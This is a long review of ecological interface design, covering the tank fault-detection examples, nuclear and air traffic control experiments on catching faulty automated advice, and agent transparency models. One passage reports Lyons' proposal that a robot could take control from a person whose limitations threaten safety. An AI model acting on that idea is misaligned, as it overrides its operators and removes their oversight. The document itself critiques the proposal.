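Each row describes the whole tank in different terms. Means-ends links connect entries in adjacent rows and show why each entry is needed and how it is carried out. For example, the link from "heating" up to the energy balance shows why the tank needs heating, and the link down to the heater shows what supplies it. An entry can have several links. Feeding cold water into the tank adds mass but also lowers the temperature, so it is linked to both conservation laws. An operator who opens the inlet valve to raise the water level will therefore also need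 more heat to maintain the temperature.

These links make it easier to search for a fault. Someone repairing a television can first ask which function has failed. If it is the power supply, they can ignore every component that doesn't serve it. A hierarchy that only divided the television into its parts wouldn't narrow the search this way, because neighbouring parts can serve different purposes.

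Vicente and Rasmussen also argued that the hierarchy suits the way people think. They cited studies in which researchers mapped the reasoning of electronics troubleshooters, chess players, programmers and nuclear operators onto such a structure. These people usually started near the top and worked down. The studies are only modest support, since a flexible scheme can fit many different records of what people said while solving a problem.

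### A leak in the tank

The second row of the table contains the relationships that ordinary gauges leave out. For the water, the relationship is a mass balance:

dM/dt = F − D − L

M is the mass of water in the tank, and dM/dt is how fast it changes. F is the flow in, D is the flow delivered through the outlet, and L is any loss. When the tank is working properly, L is zero.

Suppose the inflow gauge reads 10 kg per second, the outflow gauge reads 7 and the level is steady. A steady level means dM/dt is zero, so 0 = 10 − 7 − L, and L is 3 kg of water lost per second. Each of the three readings can look normal on its own. With separate gauges, the operator has to think to compare them, remember that the level should be rising, and do the subtraction.

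In Bainbridge's camouflaged leak, the control system keeps the level gauge reading normal, but the mass balance reveals the fault as soon as the flows differ. A designer could draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their ends. The line would be vertical when the flows match and slanted when they don't. A slanted line beside a steady level would indicate a fault.

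It wouldn't yet show what is wrong. There could be a leak, but the inflow meter could also be reading too high, the outflow meter too low, or the level gauge could be stuck. The energy balance can help here. If the water in the tank is well mixed, its temperature is steady and little heat escapes through the walls, the heater has to warm every kilogram that comes in, wherever that kilogram goes afterwards:

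H = c × F × (T − T₀)

H is the heater's power, c is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree (about 4.2 kJ), T is the temperature in the tank and T₀ is the temperature of the supply. If the supply is at 10°C and the tank is at 30°C, an inflow of 10 kg per second needs 840 kW, while 7 kg per second needs 588 kW. So if the heater is running at 840 kW, the inflow meter is probably right. The operator still has three possible explanations, and can check for a leak by sending someone to look for water on the floor. That check uses the lowest level of the hierarchy, which is one reason to keep all five levels.

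A computer could also do this subtraction and sound an alarm. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that control engineers build automatic fault detectors on the same principle, by comparing a plant with a model of it. Their approach instead shows operators the comparison and leaves them to make the diagnosis. For a single tank, an alarm seems clearly worth having, and the method doesn't rule it out. The case for the display is stronger when several constraints interact or when the model behind the alarm no longer fits the plant, because someone then has to work out which assumption has failed.

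### Skills, rules and knowledge

The hierarchy determines what information to show. To decide how to show it, Vicente and Rasmussen used Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of behaviour.

Skill-based behaviour is smooth and largely automatic, like steering a bicycle. Rule-based behaviour links a familiar cue to a familiar response, such as "if the level drops, open the inlet". Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning from an understanding of how the system works. It is slow and error-prone, but only this kind of behaviour can deal with a new problem. Ecological interface design aims to support all three without forcing people to reason harder than the task requires.

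To support skill-based behaviour, operators should be able to act directly on the display, for example by dragging the inlet valve's setting and watching the inflow bar grow. Small visual elements should combine into larger ones, just as small movements combine into routines. Vicente and Rasmussen compare this to a skilled musician, who reads a group of notes as one pattern and plays it as one movement.

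For rule-based behaviour, each constraint should have its own cue, and the cue should always mean the same thing. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows what can happen otherwise. The operators judged how much cooling water the reactor had by the level in one vessel, the pressuriser. This rule normally worked, but it failed when the coolant reached its boiling point and pockets of steam formed. The operators kept using it and concluded that there was plenty of water. A display based on the physics of the cooling system would have shown them that the coolant had reached its boiling point.

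For knowledge-based behaviour, the display should show the abstraction hierarchy. Operators can then use the screen to trace the effects of a possible action instead of holding the whole network of causes in their heads.

This division of labour depends on the claim that looking is often safer than calculating. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people judged sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. Judgements by eye were rarely exact but always close, while arithmetic produced more exact answers but a spread more than ten times as large. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that perception suits control rooms, where trained people use the same display of the same process for years, but they don't conclude that it is always better.

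### What happened when people used these displays

Much of the early evidence comes from DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a simulated plant with two reservoirs much like the heated tank. In the first experiment, which Vicente and Rasmussen summarise in their 1992 paper, people with and without expertise in the underlying theory watched the process for 25 to 30 seconds, then recalled its state and diagnosed it. One of the two displays showed only the equipment settings and the variables the operator had to keep on target. The other added the higher-level relationships, including the mass and energy balances.

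People made better diagnoses with the fuller display, but experts got most of the benefit. Accurate diagnosis was also associated with better memory for the higher-level variables, but not for the equipment settings. This fits the theory, but participants didn't control anything and had no more than one session to get used to each display.

Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1994), in *Ecological interface design and operator competencies*, therefore had students operate DURESS II, an interactive version of the simulation, for six months. As *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes, one group used an ecological display and the other used a conventional diagram of the pipes and instruments. Both groups started up, tuned and shut down the plant and dealt with routine and unusual faults, then swapped displays at the end. The ecological group generally detected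 faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately. On normal tasks the two groups took about the same time on average, but the conventional group was occasionally much slower, even after months of practice.

Six months is unusually long for an experiment of this kind, so the result isn't just a novelty effect. But each group had only a few people, so one very able student could have made a noticeable difference. The ecological display also had both more information and better graphics, and the experiment didn't test their effects separately. A plain list of calculated balances might have given some of the same benefit.

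The most realistic test took place in a full-scale simulator of a Swedish nuclear plant. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) used six licensed crews to compare three displays for the turbine side of the plant. One reproduced the plant's original wall panels on a computer. Another improved on these with small trend graphs and some combined graphics, and the third was ecological. Each crew worked through three scenarios that plant procedures could resolve and three that the procedures couldn't. An expert scored the turbine operators against solutions prepared in advance, and the analysis adjusted for workload.

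The ecological displays had a marked advantage only in the first five to ten minutes of scenarios without a procedure, before any alarm sounded. After the alarm, they made little difference, although the theory predicted a benefit there too. They also made little difference in scenarios with a procedure.

This result is narrow, but it applies to the situation the method was designed for, in which an operator is watching for a problem that nobody has described, with no alarm to help. The evidence is also limited, because with six crews there were only six scores for each combination of display, scenario type and phase. On the other hand, the crews had about seven hours of training in the experiment and far more experience with conventional displays, which probably put the ecological displays at a disadvantage.

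Catherine Burns and colleagues published the situation awareness results from the same research programme in 2008. Again, the ecological displays helped only in scenarios where operators couldn't rely on procedures. However, in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, also from the programme, Kwok (2007) used three measures of awareness and found that operators new to the ecological displays did comparably to operators with traditional ones. These findings are compatible if the gain in unanticipated scenarios is too small to show up in an overall comparison. Kwok expected awareness to improve with more training but didn't test this.

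### Objections to the method

One practical objection is that the analysis takes a lot of expert work. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), a post by one of the method's developers, warns that interviewing operators is usually not enough. For example, aeronautical engineers provided the idea for a landing display that shows how an aircraft's energy is divided between height and speed. They had found that automatic controllers were more stable with energy as feedback. Most pilots doubted that the idea would help.

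The usual defence is that the physics of a plant changes slowly, so designers can spread the cost over decades of use. This is persuasive for a reactor but less so for software that changes every month. Lau and colleagues noted that even in the nuclear industry, adoption was still limited more than fifteen years after the method appeared, partly because there had been too few realistic tests. Van Paassen and colleagues found that new aviation displays must at first supplement the existing ones, because instruments and pilot training are heavily standardised.

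The analysis can also be wrong or incomplete. Vicente and Rasmussen concede that designers can't display constraints they don't know about. They cite experiments in which people, including technical experts, estimated the likelihood of various failures from a diagram and tended to overlook causes missing from it. In another study, people with a deliberately incomplete diagram made worse decisions than people with no diagram. Vicente and Rasmussen use these studies to criticise conventional displays, but an incomplete ecological display should cause the same problems, especially if it looks complete.

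Sensors raise a similar worry because the calculated balances depend on measurements, which are noisy and sometimes wrong, and some higher-level quantities can't be measured at all. Designers can sometimes calculate a missing quantity from others, but the display then depends even more on the remaining sensors. Bijsterbosch (2015), who went on to test sensor failures in air traffic control, describes both sides of the argument in *Ecological Interface Design*. An operator may mistake a vivid picture based on bad data for the real state of the plant. But a display with several overlapping constraints also gives the operator a way to catch the bad data, as the heater's power did for the inflow meter.

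So far, the evidence favours the second view. Bijsterbosch cites several studies, mostly of industrial processes, in which people detected sensor failures at least as well with ecological displays as with conventional ones. In one study of a simulated pasteurisation plant, people diagnosed failures best with an ecological display and a full set of sensors. The benefit therefore depends partly on the plant's sensors, which a display designer may not be able to change.

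A more fundamental objection is that many kinds of work have no conservation laws. Bijsterbosch, for example, divides the constraints on an air traffic controller's sector into physical ones, such as aircraft performance, and intentional ones, which people chose, such as the rule that aircraft must stay a certain distance apart. Vicente and Rasmussen replied that the type of constraint doesn't matter in principle, provided that designers can describe it. Designers have since built ecological displays around models of heart disease risk and around the relative strength of two armies.

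This reply seems right about showing limits but weaker about finding faults. Mass can't disappear, so when the water measurements don't balance, either the plant or a sensor is at fault. But a patient can stay healthy despite a high risk score without breaking any physical law, and the mismatch need not mean anything is faulty. Aircraft can also break the separation rule while every instrument works. In such domains, a display can show what is allowed and how close the situation is to the limit, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that something has failed. Intentional limits can also change when an organisation revises its rules or priorities, and someone then has to update the analysis.

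Some criticism comes from misunderstanding what the method promises. Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014), in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, wrote that many projects, including their own, had led to usability concerns and misconceptions. They wanted to set aside the label and focus on representations that support "productive thinking". Ecological displays have no characteristic look, contrary to one misconception. The 2018 post calls the method a process for exploring the work, which can lead to very different displays in a power plant and a clinic. Designers can also combine an overall picture with detailed readings, as in the heart disease display, which shows the total risk and how much each test result contributes to it.

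Ecological interface design aims to change how operators think rather than match how they already think. The energy display did this for pilots who had treated height and speed as separate problems. In *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, students learned to resolve conflicts between aircraft, some with an ecological display and some with instruction. After the display was removed, the two groups performed about equally well, but those who had used it reasoned more laboriously and considered goals beyond the immediate conflict. This suggests that the display affected their understanding without making them better at the task in the short term.

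### Where is the automation?

The abstraction hierarchy describes the work, not who or what does it. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) state that it includes neither the controlling agent nor the path that agent takes. For example, the tank's mass balance has no term for who or what sets the inlet valve.

Ecological interface design appeals to someone supervising a decision agent mainly because the display gives them a standard for judging the agent's actions that doesn't come from the agent. If a program proposes cutting the heater to 600 kW while 10 kg of cold water enters each second, the operator can see that the tank will cool, without knowing how the program works.

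An operator who sees the leak in the mass balance may still not know that a program has been opening the inlet to compensate, or what the program will do when the valve is fully open. This knowledge is the agent and teamwork awareness that Endsley distinguishes from knowledge of the task, and even a complete description of the tank can't provide it.

Vicente and Rasmussen suggested in 1992 that displays might one day include other layers of constraint, such as the tasks and strategies of the people in control. Vicente's 1999 handbook, *Cognitive Work Analysis*, made the work domain the first of five stages of analysis. Later stages cover the tasks, the possible strategies and how people and machines divide the work, so the analyst considers automation after describing the work.

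Amelink, who studied unmanned aircraft, brought automation into the hierarchy more directly. Amelink's abstraction-sophistication analysis, as van Paassen and colleagues describe it, adds layers of automation to the usual levels of abstraction. The lowest layer is keeping the aircraft stable. If a program does this, the operator can choose a flight path, and if another program follows the path, the operator can manage the whole mission. Each added layer makes some functions less relevant to the operator and others more so. An operator managing the mission has little use for the moment-to-moment angle of the wings, but needs to know whether the fuel will last.

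Van Paassen and colleagues point out that automation can take over the middle level of a task while a person still handles the levels above and below it. For example, a car's navigation device chooses the route, and the driver picks the destination and steers. Van Paassen and colleagues therefore prefer to organise the analysis by time span, from manoeuvres that take seconds to plans that cover hours. The designer then has to decide which time spans the operator is responsible for and display the constraints that matter there. As of 2018, ecological displays for vehicles had generally covered one time span each, and nobody had built one that combined several. This matters for supervision because an operator who normally works at the level of the mission may suddenly have to take over at the level of seconds, where different constraints apply.

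## Can an ecological display reveal that a machine's advice is wrong?

Engineers at Delft University of Technology used simulated air traffic control to test whether people can use the solution space diagram to catch bad advice. The diagram is an ecological display that shows which speeds and headings would bring an aircraft too close to another. The engineers first designed it for pilots who keep their own distance from other traffic, then adapted it for controllers.

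Earlier displays for those pilots could make good advice look bad. They marked the headings that were unsafe at the current speed and the speeds that were unsafe on the current heading. According to Mulder and colleagues, the most efficient way out of a conflict was usually a small turn combined with a small change of speed. Neither change was large enough to resolve the conflict alone, so the program's recommendation often appeared inside the areas marked unsafe, and pilots lost confidence in it. The solution space diagram avoids this by showing every combination of speed and heading at once.

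### From two aircraft to a forbidden zone

Suppose aircraft A is flying north and aircraft B is flying west, both at 400 knots and at the same height. B is 20 nautical miles north-east of A. Controllers must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart.

The easiest way to predict how close they will get is to treat B as standing still and work out how A moves relative to it:

v_rel = v_A − v_B

Here v_A and v_B are the velocities (speed and direction) of the two aircraft. In this example, the relative velocity points north-east, straight at B, so the aircraft would collide in just over two minutes.

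If the relative velocity points slightly to one side of B, A will miss. Call the distance between the aircraft d, and the angle between the relative velocity and the line from A to B θ. As long as both aircraft hold their course and speed, the closest they will come is d × sin θ. They are in conflict if this is less than the required separation R, which means:

θ < arcsin(R/d)

The unsafe directions therefore form a wedge, centered on B, that is 2 × arcsin(R/d) wide. If R is 5 nautical miles and d is 20, the wedge is about 29 degrees wide.

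But a controller can't tell a pilot to fly a relative velocity. Since v_A = v_rel + v_B, adding B's velocity to every point in the wedge turns it into a zone of speeds and headings that A must avoid. The wedge keeps its shape, but its tip moves from the centre of the diagram to the end of B's velocity vector. Two circles mark A's lowest and highest possible speeds, and a line from the centre shows its current speed and heading. If the line ends inside that zone, A is in conflict with B.

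Suppose a program proposes turning A 20 degrees to the right. B's velocity hasn't changed, so in this example the turn rotates the relative velocity by only 10 degrees. The aircraft would pass 20 × sin 10°, or about 3.5 nautical miles, apart, which is too close. On the diagram, the proposed velocity would still end inside the zone. A has to turn at least 29 degrees to leave the zone, even ignoring the time the turn takes.

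Each nearby aircraft adds a zone, and any combination of speed and heading outside all the zones is safe. In the version Delft tested, a zone's colour showed how soon separation would be lost, with red for less than 90 seconds. A controller can therefore see whether a turn that solves one conflict would create another. Mulder and colleagues cite an analysis in which nearly half of all short-term conflict alerts resulted from controllers' responses to earlier alerts.

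The diagram doesn't show which safe option is best. One may involve the smallest change, another may leave more room, and a third may take the aircraft closer to its destination. The tested version also didn't account for climbs and descents.

### What a false position does to the picture

The tip of a forbidden zone shows the velocity of the aircraft that causes the zone. The zone points roughly towards that aircraft and is wider when the aircraft is closer. A controller can therefore use the zone to work out where the aircraft should be and compare this with its position on the radar screen.

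Suppose an aircraft is 20 nautical miles away and flying towards A, but the computer places it 7.5 nautical miles behind its true position. The computer then calculates the aircraft's zone for a distance of 27.5 nautical miles, which makes the zone about 21 degrees wide instead of 29.

When the other aircraft is crossing A's path, the zone also points in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, a 7.5-mile lag would place B too far east. Its zone would narrow to about 22 degrees and swing about 12 degrees clockwise. A's current velocity would then lie just outside the zone, and the computer would predict that the aircraft would pass 5.3 nautical miles apart, although they are on course to collide. A program working from the same data would not advise either aircraft to turn.

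The error is harder to see when the other aircraft is far away. At 50 nautical miles, the same lag along the line of sight narrows the zone only from 11.5 to 10 degrees. In *Supporting fault diagnosis of automated advice in a supervisory air traffic control task*, Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) judged that nobody would notice a 7.5-mile lag beyond that distance. This limit matters less in practice because controllers usually look about five minutes ahead, or roughly 40 nautical miles. Heavy traffic is a bigger problem because the zones overlap, making it hard to tell which zone belongs to which aircraft.

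### An experiment with faulty advice

For a 2015 master's thesis, Bijsterbosch tested whether people supervising automated advice could find such an error. The sixteen participants were students and staff from Delft's aerospace faculty. All knew the diagram from earlier experiments or courses, but none had worked as a controller.

Each run lasted 195 seconds at three times normal speed, with about 11 aircraft in the sector. Four advisories appeared in turn, and each took effect after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it. Bijsterbosch had scripted the advisories so that everyone received the same ones, but told participants that a computer was generating them. Traffic was either simple, with orderly streams of aircraft, or complex, with routes that crossed all over the sector.

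The radar screen showed aircraft where radar had detected them. The computer drew the forbidden zones from positions that the aircraft broadcast through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). In half of the measured runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. Some field studies had found errors this large, though others had found ADS-B accurate enough to meet separation standards. Three of the four advisories in these runs relied on the false position. A typical one directed an aircraft into a nonexistent gap between two zones.

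All participants could open the diagram for any aircraft. Half also had explicit means-ends links, which connected each zone to the aircraft that caused it. Clicking a zone highlighted the aircraft, and hovering over an aircraft highlighted its zone. The experiment therefore compared two versions of an ecological display, and didn't test whether the diagram is better than an ordinary radar screen.

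The table's rejection counts come from the thesis, and its other results come from the published paper. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the links had no effect.

| Outcome when one position was false | Simple traffic | Complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the aircraft and explaining the error | No significant difference | Better with links (p = 0.046) |
| Faulty advisories rejected, out of 24 per group | 7 without links, 11 with | 3 without links, 8 with |
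| Time taken to respond | Longer with links (p = 0.046) | No significant difference |
| Workload as participants rated it | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The test result for finding the error in complex traffic corresponds to a difference of about four people between groups of eight. This difference is large, but the evidence for it is weak. If the eight comparisons in the table were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about one in three even if the links had no effect.

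Bijsterbosch's original analysis was more favourable, with links helping in both simple (p = 0.027) and complex traffic (p = 0.022). The difference may be because Borst and colleagues counted a success only if the participant both found the aircraft and explained that its reported position was lagging. In a conference paper on the same experiment, *Sensor Failure Diagnosis in Air Traffic Control*, Bijsterbosch, Borst and colleagues (2016) also reported better detection, especially in complex traffic.

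The links seem to have helped people more with identifying the fault than with noticing it. According to Bijsterbosch, participants in both groups remarked that something was wrong, but those with links were better at saying which aircraft was responsible. Catherine Burns found a similar difference in 2000, using a simulated coal-fired power plant. People detected faults fastest with a display that did little to combine related information, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the display that combined it most.

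How people used the links also mattered. The quickest method was to click on the zones next to the proposed velocity and see which aircraft lit up. Only three of the eight people with links discovered this, and two of those three rejected most of the faulty advice. Most of the eight relied on hovering over one aircraft after another. Bijsterbosch had deliberately not taught a method, so the links might have helped more with training.

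### Why people accepted advice they distrusted

Participants accepted 67 of the 96 faulty advisories, although Bijsterbosch had warned them that positions could be wrong. They sometimes accepted an advisory without believing it, so these acceptances weren't necessarily all failures of supervision.

The simulator let participants steer an aircraft only after it had received an advisory. Many clicked "accept" just to gain control of the aircraft, then gave it a different instruction. The accept button was also above the reject button, and rejecting a conflict advisory required at least two manual commands instead of one. In the complex traffic, most participants with links found the faulty aircraft, but their rejections hardly reflected this. Participants also rated the advice lower when a position was false, even though they usually accepted it.

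Some people correctly sensed that the data were wrong but accepted the faulty advice because they had misdiagnosed the error. They thought the reported position was off to one side, which would have made the advice inefficient but not necessarily unsafe. They adjusted the advice after accepting it, then had to make further corrections when the real error caused trouble.

The experiment is also a poor guide to what happens when faults are rare. Six of the 16 advisories in the measured runs were wrong, and training had included two sensor failures. Bijsterbosch added runs without advisories to make faults seem less common, but participants still had far more reason to be suspicious than a controller whose program has been right 5,000 times in a row.

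### Did the links make people override good advice?

Unexpectedly, ten of the sixteen participants in Borst and colleagues' study tried to gain manual control of as much traffic as they could, whether or not anything was wrong. They opened the diagrams as soon as a run began and looked for their own solutions before any advice appeared. Borst and colleagues suggest the links encouraged this by showing people more ways to solve each problem.

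Three results give this explanation some support. In simple traffic, people with links agreed less with the advice even when all the data were correct. They also opened more diagrams when simple traffic included a false position, although Borst and colleagues had expected the links to make this less necessary. Finally, they gave 39 commands that changed only an aircraft's speed, compared with 24 in the other group, which suggests that they saw options the others missed.

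But the links don't seem to have made people reject more good advice. Each group received 80 correct advisories in total. The group without links rejected 8, and the group with links rejected 9. The group with links gave fewer manual commands overall, 167 compared with 182, though the difference wasn't significant. Both groups gave more than the 128 that the task required.

The difference in strategy is uncertain too. Apparently six of the eight people with links tried to take control, compared with four of the eight without. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 60% of the time. The simulator probably encouraged people in both groups to try to take control, since it gave engineers who already knew the diagram very little to do. Bijsterbosch also noticed that some people who encountered a sensor failure early became reluctant to accept advice afterwards, even in runs without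 errors.

Whether overriding correct advice does harm depends on what the controller does instead. Advice can be correct because it keeps aircraft apart, while another option is just as safe and suits the controller better. Borst and colleagues point to a lack of conformance, meaning that the scripted solutions often differed from those the participants would have chosen. If a controller replaces a safe turn with an equally safe change of speed, little is lost. The controller has also had to work out a solution, which should help them understand the traffic if the automation fails later.

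Other overrides did cause problems. Some participants created new conflicts with their own commands. Others couldn't move the aircraft they wanted to in the simulator, so they deliberately steered aircraft towards traffic they couldn't control, planning to correct the course later. Participants also tended to finish with one aircraft before looking at the next advisory. With about 11 aircraft, nobody let an advisory expire, but in a busier sector a controller who reworks every safe proposal might miss an unsafe one.

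On balance, this looks more like independent judgement than a harmful side effect. All three people who rejected nearly all the faulty advice were among the ten who tried to take control. This could easily be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if people catch errors by working out their own solution first. The group with links also lost separation between aircraft less often, though again the difference was not significant. A better test would compare each override with the advice it replaced, on safety, distance flown and the attention it took from other traffic.

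This is a problem for anyone who measures a display by how often people follow the advice. The diagram shows every safe option, so it gives people grounds to disagree with a program that offers only one. People would probably follow the advice more often if the display showed only the proposed turn, including when that turn was wrong.

### Why two sources of data mattered

The diagram alone couldn't have revealed the faulty advice in this experiment. The advisories and the forbidden zones relied on the same false position, so the proposed velocity appeared safely outside every zone. Participants could find the error only because the radar screen showed the aircraft somewhere else. The links made it easier to compare the diagram with the radar screen.

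Suppose the program receives an aircraft's position with error e₁, and the display receives it with error e₂. The operator can see a mismatch of e₁ − e₂, which is 7.5 miles if only the program has a 7.5-mile error. If both use the same faulty source, the errors are equal and the operator sees no mismatch, however large the error is.

What the operator can catch therefore depends on where the mistake enters:

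- If the data are right but the program chooses badly, the diagram shows the proposed velocity inside a forbidden zone. No second source is needed.
- If the program has false data and the diagram has correct data, the proposed velocity may again appear inside a zone, and the operator can reject it.
- If the program and the diagram share false data, the advice looks safe. The operator needs something else on the screen that comes from a different source.

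Mulder and colleagues argue that a controller with the diagram can easily check whether automated advice is correct, because the constraints in the diagram apply to both people and machines. But the display calculates those constraints from measurements, so the argument works only if the measurements are right or the controller can tell that they aren't.

In the heated tank, conservation laws provided part of that check, but no such law determines where an aircraft has to be. A position that is always about a minute out of date still moves smoothly across the screen and looks normal, whereas a sudden jump of 7.5 miles would look impossible. The check has to come from measuring the position another way.

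Radar and ADS-B suit this purpose because they mostly fail for different reasons. Borst and colleagues attribute errors in broadcast positions mainly to crowded radio frequencies, delayed messages and missed updates, while ground radar can locate an aircraft without using its broadcast position. If each source were independently wrong for one aircraft in 1,000, both would be wrong for only one in a million, and the error would stay hidden only if they were wrong in the same way. With one shared source, the error would stay hidden for one aircraft in 1,000.

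A mismatch still doesn't show which source is wrong. Bijsterbosch's participants didn't have to work this out, because they knew that any errors would be in the data behind the diagram. A working controller might have to ask the pilot for the aircraft's position, or treat both positions as possible and choose a turn that is safe either way.

As with the tank, a computer could compare the two reported positions and sound an alarm when they are more than a mile or so apart. For this fault, that seems better than asking a controller to notice a misplaced triangle. The experiment didn't really test how people handle unanticipated faults, because participants knew that position errors might occur.

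Automatic comparison can also remove the evidence an operator needs to notice that the advice is wrong. Suppose engineers combine radar and broadcast positions into one estimate and supply it to both the program and the display. This estimate will usually be more accurate than either source. But if the method of combining them fails, the aircraft symbols, forbidden zones and advice will all be wrong, yet consistent with one another. The designer could help the operator detect such errors by keeping the original radar position available on the screen, even if the program never uses it.

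## What should a display show about the agent itself?

The solution space diagram shows a controller where an aircraft can safely fly, but nothing about the program giving the advice, such as what it is trying to achieve or whether it took a storm into account. Many researchers therefore want displays to provide agent transparency, which means showing an agent's goals, reasons, expected results and uncertainty.

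Researchers who study agents usually use "transparent" to mean that people can see into the machine. In ecological interface design it means almost the opposite, that people can look through the interface and see the work. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) quotes Rasmussen and Vicente, who wanted a transparent interface "to support direct perception".

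### One advisory on two displays

The proposed 20-degree right turn would leave aircraft A about 3.5 nautical miles from aircraft B instead of the required 5. Someone may have set the program's minimum separation to 3 miles, causing the error.

The solution space diagram shows the controller that this turn is too small and which turns would work. But it doesn't show why the program got it wrong, so the controller may assume the error was a one-off and trust the next advisory.

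A display of the program's reasoning might read: "Goal: keep aircraft at least 3 miles apart with the smallest turn. Predicted separation: 3.5 miles." A controller who notices that the 3-mile minimum is wrong learns that every advisory from this program is suspect. If the controller overlooks the error, the message looks reassuring because the predicted separation meets the stated goal. The message also doesn't show which turn would keep the aircraft far enough apart.

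Showing the program's reasons is especially useful when good advice looks wrong. For example, the program might propose a 40-degree turn to keep aircraft A clear of a storm that isn't on the diagram. The turn would look needlessly large, and the controller might reject it unless a short note mentioned the storm.

### The SAT model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the best-known list of what to show about an agent. Its model, known as SAT, has three levels that match Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers why it is doing it, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain these predictions are.

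Suppose an unknown boat approaches a naval base at night, and a program proposes sending drone B to look at it by a northern route. The three levels might look like this:

| SAT level | What the display shows | A mistake the operator could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1: goals and actions | Goal: identify the boat near the east pier. Drone B is on patrol with 70% of its fuel. Proposal: send B by the northern route. | The program has picked the wrong boat. |
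| 2: reasoning | Drone A is closer but has no night camera. The direct route crosses a no-fly zone. | The no-fly zone ended an hour ago. |
| 3: projected outcomes and uncertainty | B should arrive in 9 minutes (range 7 to 13) and has an 85% chance of identifying the boat. The wind forecast is three hours old. | The boat will reach the pier in 10 minutes, so B may be too late. |

In Endsley's theory, understanding builds on perception and projection builds on understanding. Chen and colleagues didn't think their own levels had to build on each other this way. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its expected result, and could skip the reasons.

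They also didn't expect transparency to make people trust agents more. If an agent is unreliable, a display that reveals this should reduce trust. The aim is for people to accept good proposals and reject bad ones, so a study that measures only whether trust went up doesn't show whether the display worked.

Uncertainty is hard to display well. Chen and colleagues point out that an increase in the probability of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. They found no clear best format in the research, but suggest considering ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities.

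Chen and colleagues describe an ecological display in which a drone's icon is larger if the drone can arrive sooner and more opaque if it suits the task better. In the example, drone A's icon could be large but faint and drone B's smaller but solid. An operator could see at a glance why the program did not choose the closer drone.

This makes the two kinds of transparency look more alike than they are. Level 2 shows the constraints as the agent understands them, so an out-of-date no-fly zone in the agent's map will appear as a valid reason to avoid the area. An ecological display with a current map would show open airspace. The operator needs both displays to see that the agent is avoiding a no-fly zone that no longer exists.

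### What the SAT model leaves out

Joseph Lyons proposed a broader model for robots in 2013. As Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes it, the robot should give people four kinds of information about itself and its surroundings:

- The intentional model covers what the robot is for and how it pursues that purpose, including whether it might ever override a human instruction.
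- The task model covers its current goal, its progress, its abilities and the errors it tends to make.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions. For example, an operator who knows that a robot combines satellite images with ground sensors can discount its conclusions if someone has tampered with the sensors.
- The environmental model covers what it has sensed of its surroundings, such as hostile activity or time limits.

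Lyons added a teamwork model, which covers who is responsible for which task, and a human state model, which covers what the robot has detected about the workload, fatigue or distress of the person working with it.

The first four overlap heavily with the SAT model. The teamwork model supports teamwork awareness, which the original SAT model doesn't cover. With it, the operator in the drone example would know whether B will leave by itself if nobody answers. Acting on the human state model seems riskier. Lyons suggested that the robot could recommend more autonomy, or take control, when a person's limitations threaten safety. This might prevent an accident, but it also moves the operator further out of the loop when they are least able to catch up.

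A simpler set of requirements is that an agent should be observable, predictable and directable, meaning that operators can see what it is doing, anticipate what it will do next, and change what it does. In 2016, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, listed shortcomings in all three among the barriers to trusting autonomous systems. SAT levels 1 and 2 make an agent easier to observe, and level 3 makes it easier to predict, but no level lets the operator direct it. An operator who knows that the no-fly zone has ended should be able to tell the program so and get a new route. Otherwise, they can only reject the proposal and plan the flight by hand.

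*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), by the model's developers, tries to fix this by adding teamwork and two-way communication to the model. The person and the agent share their goals, reasoning and projections with each other, but the person keeps a privileged role in the agent's decisions. Holder, Huang and colleagues note in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that far fewer studies have looked at how information passes from people to agents than the reverse.

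Sanneman and Shah's *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (2022) adapts the three levels to explainable AI, the field that tries to make learned systems understandable. Level 1 explanations cover what a system did or is doing. Level 2 explanations cover why, and how this relates to the system's goals. Level 3 explanations cover what the system will do next, what it would do in a similar case, or what would have to change for it to decide differently. For the drone proposal, a level 3 explanation might be that the program would have chosen drone A if that drone had carried a night camera.

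SAFE-AI also covers systems that don't plan, such as a program that classifies medical images. It differs from the SAT model mainly in starting from what a particular user needs to know, rather than from a list of what the agent could reveal. Sanneman and Shah recommend testing explanations with SAGAT questions about the AI, which seems better than asking whether users liked them.

### Transparency now, explanations later

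Endsley separates transparency and explainability, which these models partly combine. Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, describes transparency as a real-time part of the operator's display that covers what the system knows, what it is doing and why, what it will do next, and whether it can handle the conditions ahead. Explainability is often retrospective, focuses on why the system did something, and is separate from the system's normal output. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley writes that explanations mainly serve to build the user's mental model.

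An operator with 30 seconds to judge the drone proposal can use a note that A has no night camera, but probably not a page on how the program weighs speed against sensor quality. Reading that page after the shift could still help them anticipate the program's choices the next night. The National Academies committee similarly expects explanations to inform the current decision when people have time to study them, and to help mostly with later decisions when they don't.

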